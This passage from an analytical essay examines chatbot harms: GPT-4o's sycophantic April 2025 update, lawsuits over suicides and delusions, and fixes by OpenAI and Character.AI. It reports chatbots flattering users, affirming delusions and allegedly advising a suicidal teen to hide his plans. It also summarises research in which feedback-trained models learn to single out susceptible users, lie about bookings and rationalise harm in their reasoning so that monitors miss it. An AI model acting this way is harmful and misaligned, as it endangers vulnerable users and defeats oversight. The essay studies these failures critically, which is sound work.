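The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and disliked it because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly. According to OpenAI's review, some testers felt the model was "slightly" off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the team had identified the problem before release.

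OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy, so there was no score to weigh against the A/B test. The process lacked one even though its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022 and OpenAI's own Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI went with the users' ratings, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It began the release on 24 April and finished the next day.

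Users noticed at once and complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. It told one user that a café serving soggy cereal had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI concluded in its review that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably made the problem worse.

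Iterative deployment seems to have been only a partial success here. HH was so obsequious that people made fun of it. The public found the error within days, mostly through silly questions, and OpenAI withdrew the update and published a frank account of its mistake. But the version it restored, known as GG and dating from late March, was also sycophantic, in a way that was easier to believe. Altman himself said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Adam Raine died two weeks before HH came out, and Brooks asked his question about pi a week after OpenAI had withdrawn it.

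Conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude suggest that the link between approval and harm extends beyond one update. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automatic classifiers to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, among 1.5 million ordinary conversations and more than 500,000 others that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such distortion. The same was true of conversations in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by filing documents or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended.

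By contrast, approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice, typically by sending a message it had written for them. Many of them regretted it within the same conversation. Ratings can therefore reveal a harm only if the user recognises it. The study is limited because each rating applies to a whole conversation, the people who leave ratings may be unusual, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sober reply.

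Sharma and colleagues also tested one of the scoring models that developers use in place of human raters. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit a harmful kind of deference or validation from Claude, generated up to 32 replies to each, and had the scoring model choose the best. It chose replies with this fault about as often as random selection would have.

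User approval can become the main target in developing companion chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chat model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The developers screened for unsafe content and had testers attack each version before release. To judge whether a version was better, they gave it to about 10 per cent of users for a week and measured how many used it and how much. Version 11 raised the amount of use by 18.2 per cent and counted as a notable success, while version 12 lowered it by 2.9 per cent and counted as a setback.

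A user who stops seeing friends to talk to the chatbot would improve both measures. The main characteristics the developers tracked in replies included emoji, excessive length, a preachy tone and needless refusals, but not emotional reliance. A week is also a short time for detecting such reliance, given that Pierre, the Belgian who died in 2023, talked to the chatbot Eliza for six weeks.

### Faults that appear only with some users

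A chatbot may treat nearly everyone well and a few people badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how training on users' ratings can unintentionally cause this.

The researchers started with a small version of Llama that its developer had already trained to be safe. This chatbot talked to users simulated by another language model, which rated each conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot to produce more of what earned approval, and repeated the cycle. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user with software that always failed.

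When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few cycles. As a therapist, it encouraged drug use, and as a booking assistant, it claimed to have made bookings that did not exist. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest approved of sound advice. Even when just 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to identify them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful impulses, while still advising everyone else properly.

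If two of a chatbot's 100 users approve only of encouragement and the rest only of sound advice, it gets 98 thumbs-up by giving everyone sound advice and two by encouraging everyone. It gets all 100 if it can tell the two groups apart and give each what it approves of, so training pushes it towards doing that.

Standard tests did not find the fault. The chatbot that had learned to exploit 2 per cent of its users scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because none of them came from a user with the traits that set off the behaviour. Attempts to fix the behaviour could also make it harder to detect. When the researchers mixed in ordinary safety training, up to three-quarters of the data, the therapy chatbot's behaviour improved little but its benchmark scores rose. When they used another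 model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began talking users out of their trips.

The researchers also had models write out their reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the models almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor that checked it for signs of malice would usually have found none.

The study's main weakness is that it simulated its users. The profiles of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, which gave the chatbot an obvious clue, although the effect persisted when the researchers left out such descriptions. The researchers did not train on real people's ratings because of cost and ethical problems. There is also no public evidence that ChatGPT learned to single out susceptible users in this way. The known cases also fit a simpler explanation,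 that a chatbot agrees equally with everyone and so endangers mainly those who bring it a dangerous idea. In either case, healthy employees chatting with the model before release are a poor substitute for the people at risk. Psychiatric studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of people are prone to delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so the susceptible group may be larger than the one in the experiment.

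Williams and colleagues published a warning about training on user ratings in November 2024, about five months before OpenAI added its thumbs-up signal to GPT-4o's training. They had trained on ratings alone, whereas OpenAI used the thumbs-up signal alongside many others.

Later researchers have tried to bring people back into the tests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with participants in the United States, Britain and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, whether those tactics change what people believe and do. Researchers cannot ethically expose people in a psychotic episode to a model that might make them worse, so they will still need to simulate the gravest cases. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) uses scenarios about adolescents written by clinicians, and varies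 how the teenager responds within the same scenario, so researchers can see whether a model that supports a cooperative teenager also copes with one who resists help.

### Rare events and false alarms

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another estimate was that 0.07 per cent showed signs of possible psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

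Such small percentages make detection difficult. Imagine a very good classifier for signs of psychosis or mania. It catches 99 per cent of the users who have them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99 per cent of those who don't (its specificity). Applied to 800 million people, it gives these results:

| | Signs present | Signs absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 554,400 | 7,994,400 | 8,548,800 |
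| Not flagged | 5,600 | 791,445,600 | 791,451,200 |
| Total | 560,000 | 799,440,000 | 800,000,000 |

Only about 6.5 per cent of the alarms are correct. The classifier is rarely wrong about any one person, but so many people lack the signs that wrongly flagging 1 per cent of them produces far more false alarms than there are real cases. If checking an alarm took ten minutes, OpenAI would need about 36,000 full-time reviewers.

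False positives also affect the prevalence estimates. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.07 per cent of healthy users would produce an estimate of 0.07 per cent even if nobody were ill. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in method could change its figures substantially, and compared the task to screening for a rare disease.

Grave harms are rarer still. Suppose an error seriously harms one user in a million. The chance that at least one case occurs among n users is

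1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n

This reaches 95 per cent only when n is about three million. Even then, someone would have to learn of the case and connect it with the chatbot. If that happened with one case in ten, n would have to be about 30 million.

A developer would also need to distinguish harm that the chatbot caused from illness that would have occurred anyway. Suppose an update raised the weekly share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07 to 0.08 per cent, which would be 80,000 more people among ChatGPT's 800 million users. An A/B test would need about 1.2 million users in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual standard of statistical significance. Most clinical trials are far smaller, but a company with that many users could run such a test if it tracked these signs.

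### Why the companies held back

False alarms are a problem for users as well as for companies. A chatbot that treats every dark joke as an emergency is irritating, and some people will switch to another. This is partly why the developers of the social chat model counted preachiness and needless refusals as faults. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) lists connecting warning signs "without overreacting in ordinary conversations" among its aims.

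Privacy is the other reason the errors were not caught first. OpenAI cited it for not referring self-harm cases to the police, and it also restricts research. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't follow a user whose beliefs changed over several weeks. Moore and colleagues had eight people remove identifying details from their excerpts by hand. The team could not do this reliably for the longer histories, so it did not publish them. Other researchers therefore lack the material most useful for testing long conversations.

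These reasons are weaker than they appear. By August 2025 OpenAI was already sending conversations to human reviewers when its systems detected a user planning to hurt someone else, so it had evidently accepted some intrusion on privacy and some false alarms for that purpose. A company can also find a fault in its model without reading everyone's messages. Sharma and colleagues used a tool that groups conversations and summarises the patterns without showing researchers the raw text.

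False alarms also matter less when the aim is to correct the model. A 6.5 per cent success rate would be a poor basis for sending police to people's homes, but it would help an engineer who wanted to see how ChatGPT was answering people with signs of psychosis. The engineer would have to look through about 1,400 randomly chosen users to expect to find one such person, but could expect to find six or seven among 100 users flagged by the imaginary classifier. The other 93 or so would only have had someone look at their conversations, which could be done with permission or after removing their names.

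A second check would help when the company wanted to contact someone. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 87 per cent of the users flagged by both would be real cases. But two classifiers reading the same messages tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. By November 2025, three months after the Raines sued, OpenAI had started searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

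## Did the chatbots cause the harm, and was the fault in their values?

The low-stakes discovery claim concerns value errors that do harm. If Adam Raine would have died in April 2025 whatever ChatGPT had written to him, finding a fault in ChatGPT sooner could not have saved him. If ChatGPT contributed to his death only because it misread him, the fault was a lack of skill, and his case is poor evidence about how AI systems acquire bad values. The cases therefore bear on the claim only if a chatbot made some of the outcomes worse, at least partly because of what it tended to favour.

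People who argue about whether chatbots "cause" harm may be asking whether a chatbot wrote harmful things, whether its messages changed what happened to the reader, or whether chatbots raise or lower the overall number of suicides and psychotic episodes. The answers can differ, because a chatbot could write something harmful to a man who ignores it, or push one person towards suicide while helping ten others through a bad night.

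### What chat logs can show

A complete log shows what the chatbot wrote. The *New York Times* had Allan Brooks's entire conversation, and *La Libre*'s reporters read Pierre's, so outsiders have confirmed the substance of both. In Adam's case, the public has only the family's excerpts and the two sides' competing counts.

Whether a reply was harmful is partly a matter of judgement. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate replies to users in distress as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had rated at random. But the worst messages in the complaints aren't borderline. If the excerpts are fair, ChatGPT advised a suicidal boy to hide the signs of his plans from his family, and few clinicians would be likely to defend that.

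A log is weaker evidence that the messages changed the outcome, because it can't show what the same person would have done without them. It does contain clues, such as who raised an idea first. ChatGPT advised Brooks to warn the authorities about his discovery, and he did. He is very unlikely to have written to the National Security Agency about chronoarithmics otherwise, since the theory came out of the conversation. A log can also show whether the user was moving towards safety or away from it when a reply arrived. Michael Lines allegedly wrote that he feared he was deluded, and Adam allegedly wrote that he wanted somebody to find out and stop him. Both were edging towards safety, and in both cases the chatbot allegedly argued the other way.

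Evidence from outside the log can also help. According to KQED, Mathias Habib wrote on the back of one of his paintings, "The flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN". "Flourishing" is one of the words his father counted in the chats. Mathias had also been reading about a Stoic emperor and could have come across the idea there, but the inscription suggests that he carried the theme of the conversations into the rest of his life.

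Timing is harder to interpret. Megan Garcia's complaint alleges that her son died moments after telling a chatbot he would "come home right now", as Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports. Little else could have influenced him in that time, but the timing doesn't show whether the chatbot's reply led him to decide or whether he wrote to it because he had already decided.

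OpenAI's argument that Adam had been suicidal for years has a similar limit. Such a history is good evidence that ChatGPT did not give him the idea, but a few bad replies are also most likely to affect people who are already at risk. Fortune reports that the seven suits of November 2025 claim ChatGPT drove people to suicide and delusion even when they had no earlier mental health problems, which would counter this defence. But families can be wrong about whether there were earlier problems, as the Raines were when they did not know that their son was suicidal.

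The case for a causal link is stronger for some of the delusions. When doctors suspect that a drug has a side effect, they check whether the symptom goes away after the patient stops taking it. No comparable check is possible after a death, but Brooks's experience comes close to one. His belief grew out of one conversation and collapsed on the day another chatbot contradicted it. Cannabis, and possibly a manic episode, may have made him more susceptible, but neither would explain why the belief ended when it did.

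### Altman's 1,500 people a week

Altman's figure of 1,500 people a week who might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves also appears in a *News Alert* (2025) by the Raines' lawyers. They wrote that he had "admitted" it and placed it among the red flags inside OpenAI, which makes it sound like something the company had counted.

Altman worked out the figure of 1,500 a week in his head during an interview with Tucker Carlson in September 2025. He started from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and took 10 per cent of that, because he said about 10 per cent of the world was talking to ChatGPT. He added "assuming this is right", according to the transcript published by The Singju Post. He said the users who died had "probably" talked to ChatGPT about suicide, and that ChatGPT probably hadn't saved them. Fortune (2025) compared his starting figure with the World Health Organization's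 figure of about 720,000 suicides a year. That is about 13,800 a week, so the result should be nearer 1,400 than 1,500.

In general terms, the calculation is

deaths among users per week = suicides worldwide per week × share of people who use ChatGPT × k

where k is the suicide rate among users divided by the rate among people in general. Altman left k out, which amounts to setting it at 1. Users may in fact differ from other people in age, income and country, and ChatGPT may itself raise or lower their risk. He also assumed that the people who died had discussed suicide with the chatbot, though some suicidal people tell nobody and others use ChatGPT only for recipes.

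Suppose ChatGPT's users are otherwise like everyone else. If ChatGPT prevented a fifth of the suicides among them, k would be 0.8 and about 1,100 users a week would die by suicide. If it increased suicides by a fifth, about 1,700 would. Altman's method would give the same estimate in both cases because it leaves out the chatbot's effect. In April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, the method would have given about 900. The estimate would have grown by more than half in five months even if ChatGPT's treatment of suicidal users had not changed.

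The true value of k would be hard to find in national statistics, because an effect of 20 per cent in either direction would change the worldwide total by only 2 per cent, and many other things affect suicide rates. OpenAI's own data are not much easier to interpret. Even if all 1,400 of the estimated deaths were among the roughly 1.2 million weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, fewer than one in 800 of those users would die in a given week. Neither these deaths nor the survival of the other users is evidence of whether ChatGPT helped or harmed them.

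### Studies of help and harm

Comparing similar people who do and don't use a chatbot would give better evidence. A month-long trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology provides some of this evidence. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 participants to nine groups and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The groups differed in whether people typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to an emotionally engaging one, and in whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it. According to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers registered their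 main questions in advance, so they could not choose them to suit the results.

Fang and colleagues found that heavy use was still linked to worse outcomes after they accounted for how lonely each person was at the start. Initial loneliness predicted loneliness at the end far better than anything about the chatbot did. The researchers did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot, so the link between heavy use and worse outcomes is only a correlation.

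They did assign the voices at random. Among people who spent equal time with ChatGPT, those using either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though this advantage disappeared with heavier use. But the voices also led people to talk for longer, so comparing people who spent equal time partly undoes the random assignment. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent on the chatbot.

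On average, loneliness and contact with other people both fell a little over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays or the season, caused these changes.

The trial also differs greatly from the cases that went to court. Its participants used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. By March, Adam was averaging eight times as much as the trial's heaviest user. The trial was too small and short to measure deaths. At the worldwide suicide rate, researchers would have to run about 150 trials of this size and length to expect a single suicide.

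*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week-long study of companion chatbots, included a control group. Participants felt less lonely after each daily session with the chatbot. Loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, perhaps because answering the same questions every day has its own effect. Still, chatbot users were clearly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days. The analysis covered only people who completed all seven days, so it left out anyone who disliked the experience enough to stop. The relief seems real, if modest. But users could feel better for a few hours after each session while growing dependent on the chatbot, and a week is too short to reveal that.

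The most striking evidence of benefit comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,006 adult students in late 2021. All had used the companion app Replika for more than a month. Thirty students, or 3 per cent, wrote without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said it was "solely responsible" for this on at least one occasion. Students were about three times as likely to think Replika encouraged their contact with other people as to think it replaced that contact.

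A student who says an app saved her life may be right, but she can't know what she would have done without it. People who had died could not answer the survey, and people whom Replika had upset had probably stopped using it within the month. Maples and colleagues themselves warn of selection bias. Replika also differed from the ChatGPT that Adam used. Clinical psychologists had written scripts for common therapeutic exchanges, and certain keywords about depression, suicide or abuse immediately triggered a referral to human help. If Replika did save some of the 30, part of the credit may belong to those safeguards rather than to the language model.

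The lawsuits have the opposite bias, since families sue over deaths and not over crises that passed. Neither source can show whether chatbots do more good than harm. The logs that Moore and colleagues studied and the Danish psychiatric notes can't show this either, because the researchers selected both for signs of harm.

However, the low-stakes discovery claim doesn't depend on whether chatbots do more good than harm. If a chatbot prevented 300 suicides a week and caused 100, withdrawing it would lead to more deaths, and its developer could truthfully call it beneficial. But it would still have a fault that causes 100 deaths a week, and the claim is about whether someone finds and removes that fault. Even if OpenAI is right that ChatGPT helps most people who confide in it, that doesn't support the claim.

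### What the courts have decided

Judges have not yet ruled on cause in the best-known cases. Garcia and Character Technologies settled before she had to prove her allegations. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) treat Judge Conway's order in that case as part of a broader shift by courts toward classifying software as a product rather than a service. That shift affects which legal rules apply, but a family suing over a defective product still has to show that the defect caused the harm.

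Accounts of such rulings often make them sound more final than they are. Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers worked on Garcia's case, said the order placed Character.AI's founders under the court's jurisdiction, though Conway had given Garcia 90 days to look for evidence on that point. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, as a defence for chatbots. Where a company can't use that defence, the plaintiffs still have to prove their case.

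In April 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to halt a federal suit against OpenAI over a man with delusions who killed his mother and then himself. His ruling rested on "doubt" that a similar case in state court would resolve the matter, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, so he did not need to consider what ChatGPT had done. The 13 new suits that Bernard and Hendrix describe from one week of October 2026 added only allegations, and OpenAI's liability was still undecided at the start of December.

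If one of these cases reaches a jury, the family will have to show that ChatGPT more probably than not contributed to the harm. In California the contribution must be substantial, but it need not be the only cause. Statistics could help if researchers knew how much a given kind of use raises the risk. Suppose it multiplies the risk of suicide by R. Then the share of deaths among such users that would not have happened without it is roughly

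(R − 1) / R

If R is 1.5, that share is a third, and any particular death among these users probably would have happened anyway. The share exceeds half only when R is greater than 2. None of the studies described here estimates R for a teenager who talks to a chatbot for hours a day about suicide. Jurors would have to rely on the messages and on experts who disagree about them. Their verdict would decide who pays in one case, and other families could not assume that the same answer applied to theirs.

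### Agreement, recognition and misuse

There are four main explanations of what went wrong in the chatbots' replies. The model may have learned from users' approval to tend to agree with them. It may have followed a bad rule that its developer wrote. It may have failed to recognise that the user was in distress. Or the user may have misused it. More than one can be true of the same conversation.

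Altman told Carlson that OpenAI publishes its Model Spec partly so that people who see ChatGPT do something they dislike can ask, "Is that a bug or is that intended?" It is a good question to ask of each explanation.

The lawsuits filed in November 2025 blame sycophancy, and both OpenAI's review of its April 2025 update and experiments by Williams and colleagues identify training on users' approval as a possible cause. A sycophantic model would probably agree with whatever the user says, as Eliza did with Pierre's despair and ChatGPT did with Brooks's theory.

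Agreeableness explains Adam's case less well. When he wanted to leave a sign for his family, ChatGPT advised against it, whereas an agreeable chatbot would have told him to go ahead. The reply could have come from a tendency to keep what the user confides within the conversation, or from a clumsy attempt at caution. The excerpts aren't enough to tell which.

There is some evidence that the chatbots failed to recognise distress, which would be a lack of skill rather than a fault in their values. On the day the Raines sued, a medical journal published a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answered questions about suicide. The three generally avoided the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones that could still lead to harm, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). That October, OpenAI amended the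 Model Spec to tell its models to pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk, which suggests that they had been missing some.

But ChatGPT named Adam's suicidal ideation a month before he died, so whatever went wrong after that was not because it couldn't recognise his distress. A failure to recognise distress is a more plausible explanation for the early part of Mathias's conversations, which was about Stoic philosophy, but a poor explanation for late March, when he asked outright whether he should kill himself.

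One way to tell whether a model lacks skill or has a faulty disposition is to ask it the same question in neutral terms. Brooks did roughly this with Gemini, which dismissed his theory only after he dropped his enthusiastic tone. Gemini could evidently judge the theory, but whether it did seems to have depended on his tone. The same was probably true of ChatGPT, which called the work false once Brooks confronted it with Gemini's answers.

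OpenAI's lawyers say misuse caused Adam's actions, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025). Adam did get past refusals by giving innocent reasons for his questions. Altman described the same loophole to Carlson, saying that users could get answers ChatGPT would otherwise withhold by claiming to be writing fiction or doing medical research. He thought it would be reasonable to close the loophole for minors, and perhaps for adults in a fragile state, by refusing their requests regardless of the reason they gave. In Altman's account, the loophole existed because OpenAI chose to trust its users, and the company could choose differently for children.

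Misuse also explains only some of the replies. Adam did not have to trick ChatGPT into telling him that his brother knew only part of him, or that he was wise not to confide in his mother. Brooks used ChatGPT much as OpenAI advertises it, to explore his curiosity and learn.

### The rules that OpenAI allegedly relaxed

The Raines amended their complaint on 22 October 2025 to put more weight on OpenAI's written rules. According to the lawyers' *News Alert*, OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT since 2022 to refuse conversations about self-harm with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI issued new guidelines under which ChatGPT was to "not change or quit the conversation" when a user brought up self-harm, though also not to encourage or enable it. On 12 February 2025, two months before Adam died, OpenAI allegedly replaced the ban on encouraging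 self-harm with a weaker instruction to "take care in risky situations" and try to prevent imminent harm. Its list of forbidden content included copyright violations but no longer included suicide.

The lawyers say both changes were meant to increase engagement. They had earlier alleged reckless indifference but now accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct. OpenAI declined to discuss the details and said it continually refines its systems to protect users better, according to Jungco (2025), in *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*.

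The *News Alert* quotes only short phrases from the rules, and the original policy may have been narrower than those quotations suggest. According to Jungco, the 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse prompts that promote, encourage or depict self-harm. A boy who writes that he feels life is meaningless isn't doing any of those things, so ChatGPT might have been allowed to talk to him under the old rules too.

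The lawyers cite Adam's use of ChatGPT as evidence that the February change mattered. In January he and ChatGPT exchanged a few dozen messages a day, 1.6 per cent of which contained self-harm language. By April they were exchanging 300 a day, and 17 per cent contained it. But a boy whose condition was getting worse might have written more, and more darkly, under any rule, and Adam was already discussing suicide methods with ChatGPT in January, before the change. He began using ChatGPT regularly only in September 2024, after the first change, so his logs can't be used to judge that change's effect.

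The numbers also appear to conflict. Seventeen per cent of 300 messages is about 50 a day, or roughly 560 in the eleven days of April before he died, but the original complaint reported only 377 messages flagged for self-harm in all his time using ChatGPT. Either the two counts measure different things, perhaps because one includes ChatGPT's replies, or one of them is wrong. A fairer test would compare how ChatGPT treated many users in similar distress just before and just after each change. OpenAI could run that comparison, and the families' lawyers could ask for it.

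Staying in the conversation is not obviously wrong either. A flat refusal can leave a suicidal person alone at the worst moment. Counsellors on crisis lines try to keep callers talking and to avoid encouraging self-harm, and they do both every day, although the *News Alert* calls that combination an impossible contradiction. OpenAI still believes in doing both. Five days after the amended complaint, it published a model answer to a frightened user with delusions, in which ChatGPT denies the delusion, offers a crisis number and invites the user to keep talking. The change to the rules did make the chatbot's task harder, because staying in a conversation for months without doing harm takes a great deal of judgement, far more than refusing does. OpenAI allegedly gave that task to a model after a week of safety testing.

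The rules cannot be the whole explanation either. If both sets of quotations are accurate, ChatGPT broke the May 2024 rule against enabling self-harm when it gave Adam information about methods. It also broke the weaker February 2025 rule, since a boy who has just described several suicide attempts is in imminent danger on any ordinary reading. Developers train a model to follow its rules, but it may follow some better than others. ChatGPT seems to have followed the instruction to stay in the conversation without following the one to protect the user.

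### Whose values were at fault?

If ChatGPT had instead faithfully followed a bad rule, this would still be a value error of a kind, because its behaviour would be harmful and it would be disposed to favour the wrong thing. But the mistake would have begun with the people who wrote the rule and decided how to weigh engagement against safety. Training would have worked as they intended, so building a more obedient model would not have helped and might have made things worse. Altman accepted this kind of responsibility when Carlson asked who made such decisions, replying that the person to hold accountable "is me" because he could overrule those decisions.

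The distinction matters to the low-stakes discovery claim because the two kinds of error come to light differently. OpenAI wrote the rule, so it didn't have to infer it from the model's behaviour. It also knew when the rule took effect and could rewrite it, and only had to discover how the rule affected users. If a developer takes months to learn the effects of its own published rule, that reflects worse on iterative deployment than being slow to find a habit nobody intended.

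However, the claim is meant to reassure people about future systems that might acquire values nobody chose. A company that knowingly accepts a risk to its users may deserve blame, but its decision is weak evidence about whether unintended values become apparent in time. The most useful cases for that question are those in which training produced something the developer did not intend.

Brooks's case is the clearest of these. No rule told ChatGPT to endorse chronoarithmics, and the Model Spec discouraged flattery. In October 2025 OpenAI added an explicit instruction not to affirm ungrounded beliefs that may be related to mental distress, and described this as a longstanding goal, so by Altman's test the behaviour was a bug. Brooks had not tried to bypass any safeguard. He repeatedly expressed doubts, which gave ChatGPT chances to apply its mathematical knowledge, but it kept telling him what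 he hoped to hear.

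## How quickly and how well were the errors corrected once they were known?

Character Technologies changed its app on the day Megan Garcia sued, but it took another 13 months to stop teenagers from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model 38 days after the Raines sued.

| | Juliana Peralta | Sewell Setzer III | Adam Raine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Character.AI | Character.AI | ChatGPT |
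| Death | November 2023 | 28 February 2024 | 11 April 2025 |
| Lawsuit | September 2025, about 22 months after the death | 22 October 2024, 237 days after the death | 26 August 2025, 137 days after the death |
| First product change | 22 October 2024, about 11 months before the lawsuit | 22 October 2024, the day of the lawsuit | No later than 3 October 2025, 38 days after the lawsuit |
| Main product change | 25 November 2025, about two years after the death | 25 November 2025, 636 days after the death | 3 October 2025, 175 days after the death |

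Sources disagree about the dates of two of the deaths. Kentucky's attorney general appeared to place Peralta's death in 2025. Dupré dates Setzer's death to April 2024 and eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* dates it to 2023, but the court order's account of his last days fits only February 2024. OpenAI first described its October update in detail on 27 October, 62 days after the Raines sued.

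Each company knew of a case by the time it was sued over it, and may have known sooner. Peralta's parents sued almost a year after the first correction to the app she had used, so her death is not known to have contributed to that correction.

### Restrictions at Character.AI

The changes of October 2024 were meant to block sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek. Character Technologies had probably started work on them before Garcia sued, since a company can hardly build and test such a filter in a day. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes a later round of changes. The app would link to a suicide prevention line when a conversation touched on self-harm, and remind users when they had been talking for an hour. Planned parental controls would show parents how long their child spent on the app and which characters the child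 talked to most. Sewell's parents, who did not understand what the app was until after he died, could have learned a lot from this information.

These measures did not reliably stop the behaviour. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, found a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had logged more than 3,000 conversations. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the character kept flirting with a reporter after she said she was a child. The reporter was an adult, so the filter may have relied on the age given for her account and ignored what she wrote. Still, journalists had again found behaviour similar to what the company had set out to prevent a year earlier.

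On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It limited them to two hours a day at first, lowered the limit over the following weeks, and promised them other activities, such as making videos and stories with the characters. eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator, confirms that the ban took effect on 25 November. About 10 per cent of the app's 20 million users were under 18, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

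In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE, the company referred to concerns about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This was a considerable concession, because the company had until then mainly tried to filter what the characters wrote. It now accepted that conversations might be harmful even if they contained nothing forbidden.

The ban keeps teenagers away from the characters but does not change how the characters tend to behave. Adults can still talk to them for as long as they like, and Pierre, the Belgian who died in 2023, was in his thirties. Meetali Jain, who represents several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but told Nolan that it left in place the design features that foster dependence in both adults and children. She also worried about teenagers who would suddenly lose a chatbot they depended on, and asked how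 the company would check ages. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports similar doubts about the age checks. The ban does not protect a child who has given a false birth date unless the company's age-estimation system detects it.

### OpenAI's update of October 2025

OpenAI tried to change the model itself by writing detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations, which it used both to train the model and to measure its behaviour. More than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal replies and rating the model's own. OpenAI also began routing conversations to a safer model when they became sensitive. It added reminders to take a break during long sessions and introduced parental controls at around the same time.

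OpenAI measured the effect on the model by testing the August and October versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about each of three subjects, and automatically grading how many replies complied with its guides. It also estimated the change in real conversations, and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the October version with GPT-4o, the model Adam had used.

| Subject | August score | October score | Fall in test failures | Estimated fall in real conversations | Fall compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
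|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The first two columns got the most attention, but they probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it acknowledges that the low initial scores reflect this. If two equally good models each failed in 10 per cent of conversations, independently of each other, a test made up entirely of the first model's failures would give the first model a score of zero and the second about 90 per cent.

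The clinicians saw a smaller change than the automatic grader did, even though they were comparing the new version with GPT-4o, which did worse than GPT-5 in independent tests. This may be partly because the grader applied OpenAI's guides, while the clinicians also used their own judgement. Since clinicians agree only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, many might still object to some replies from a model that scores 97 per cent.

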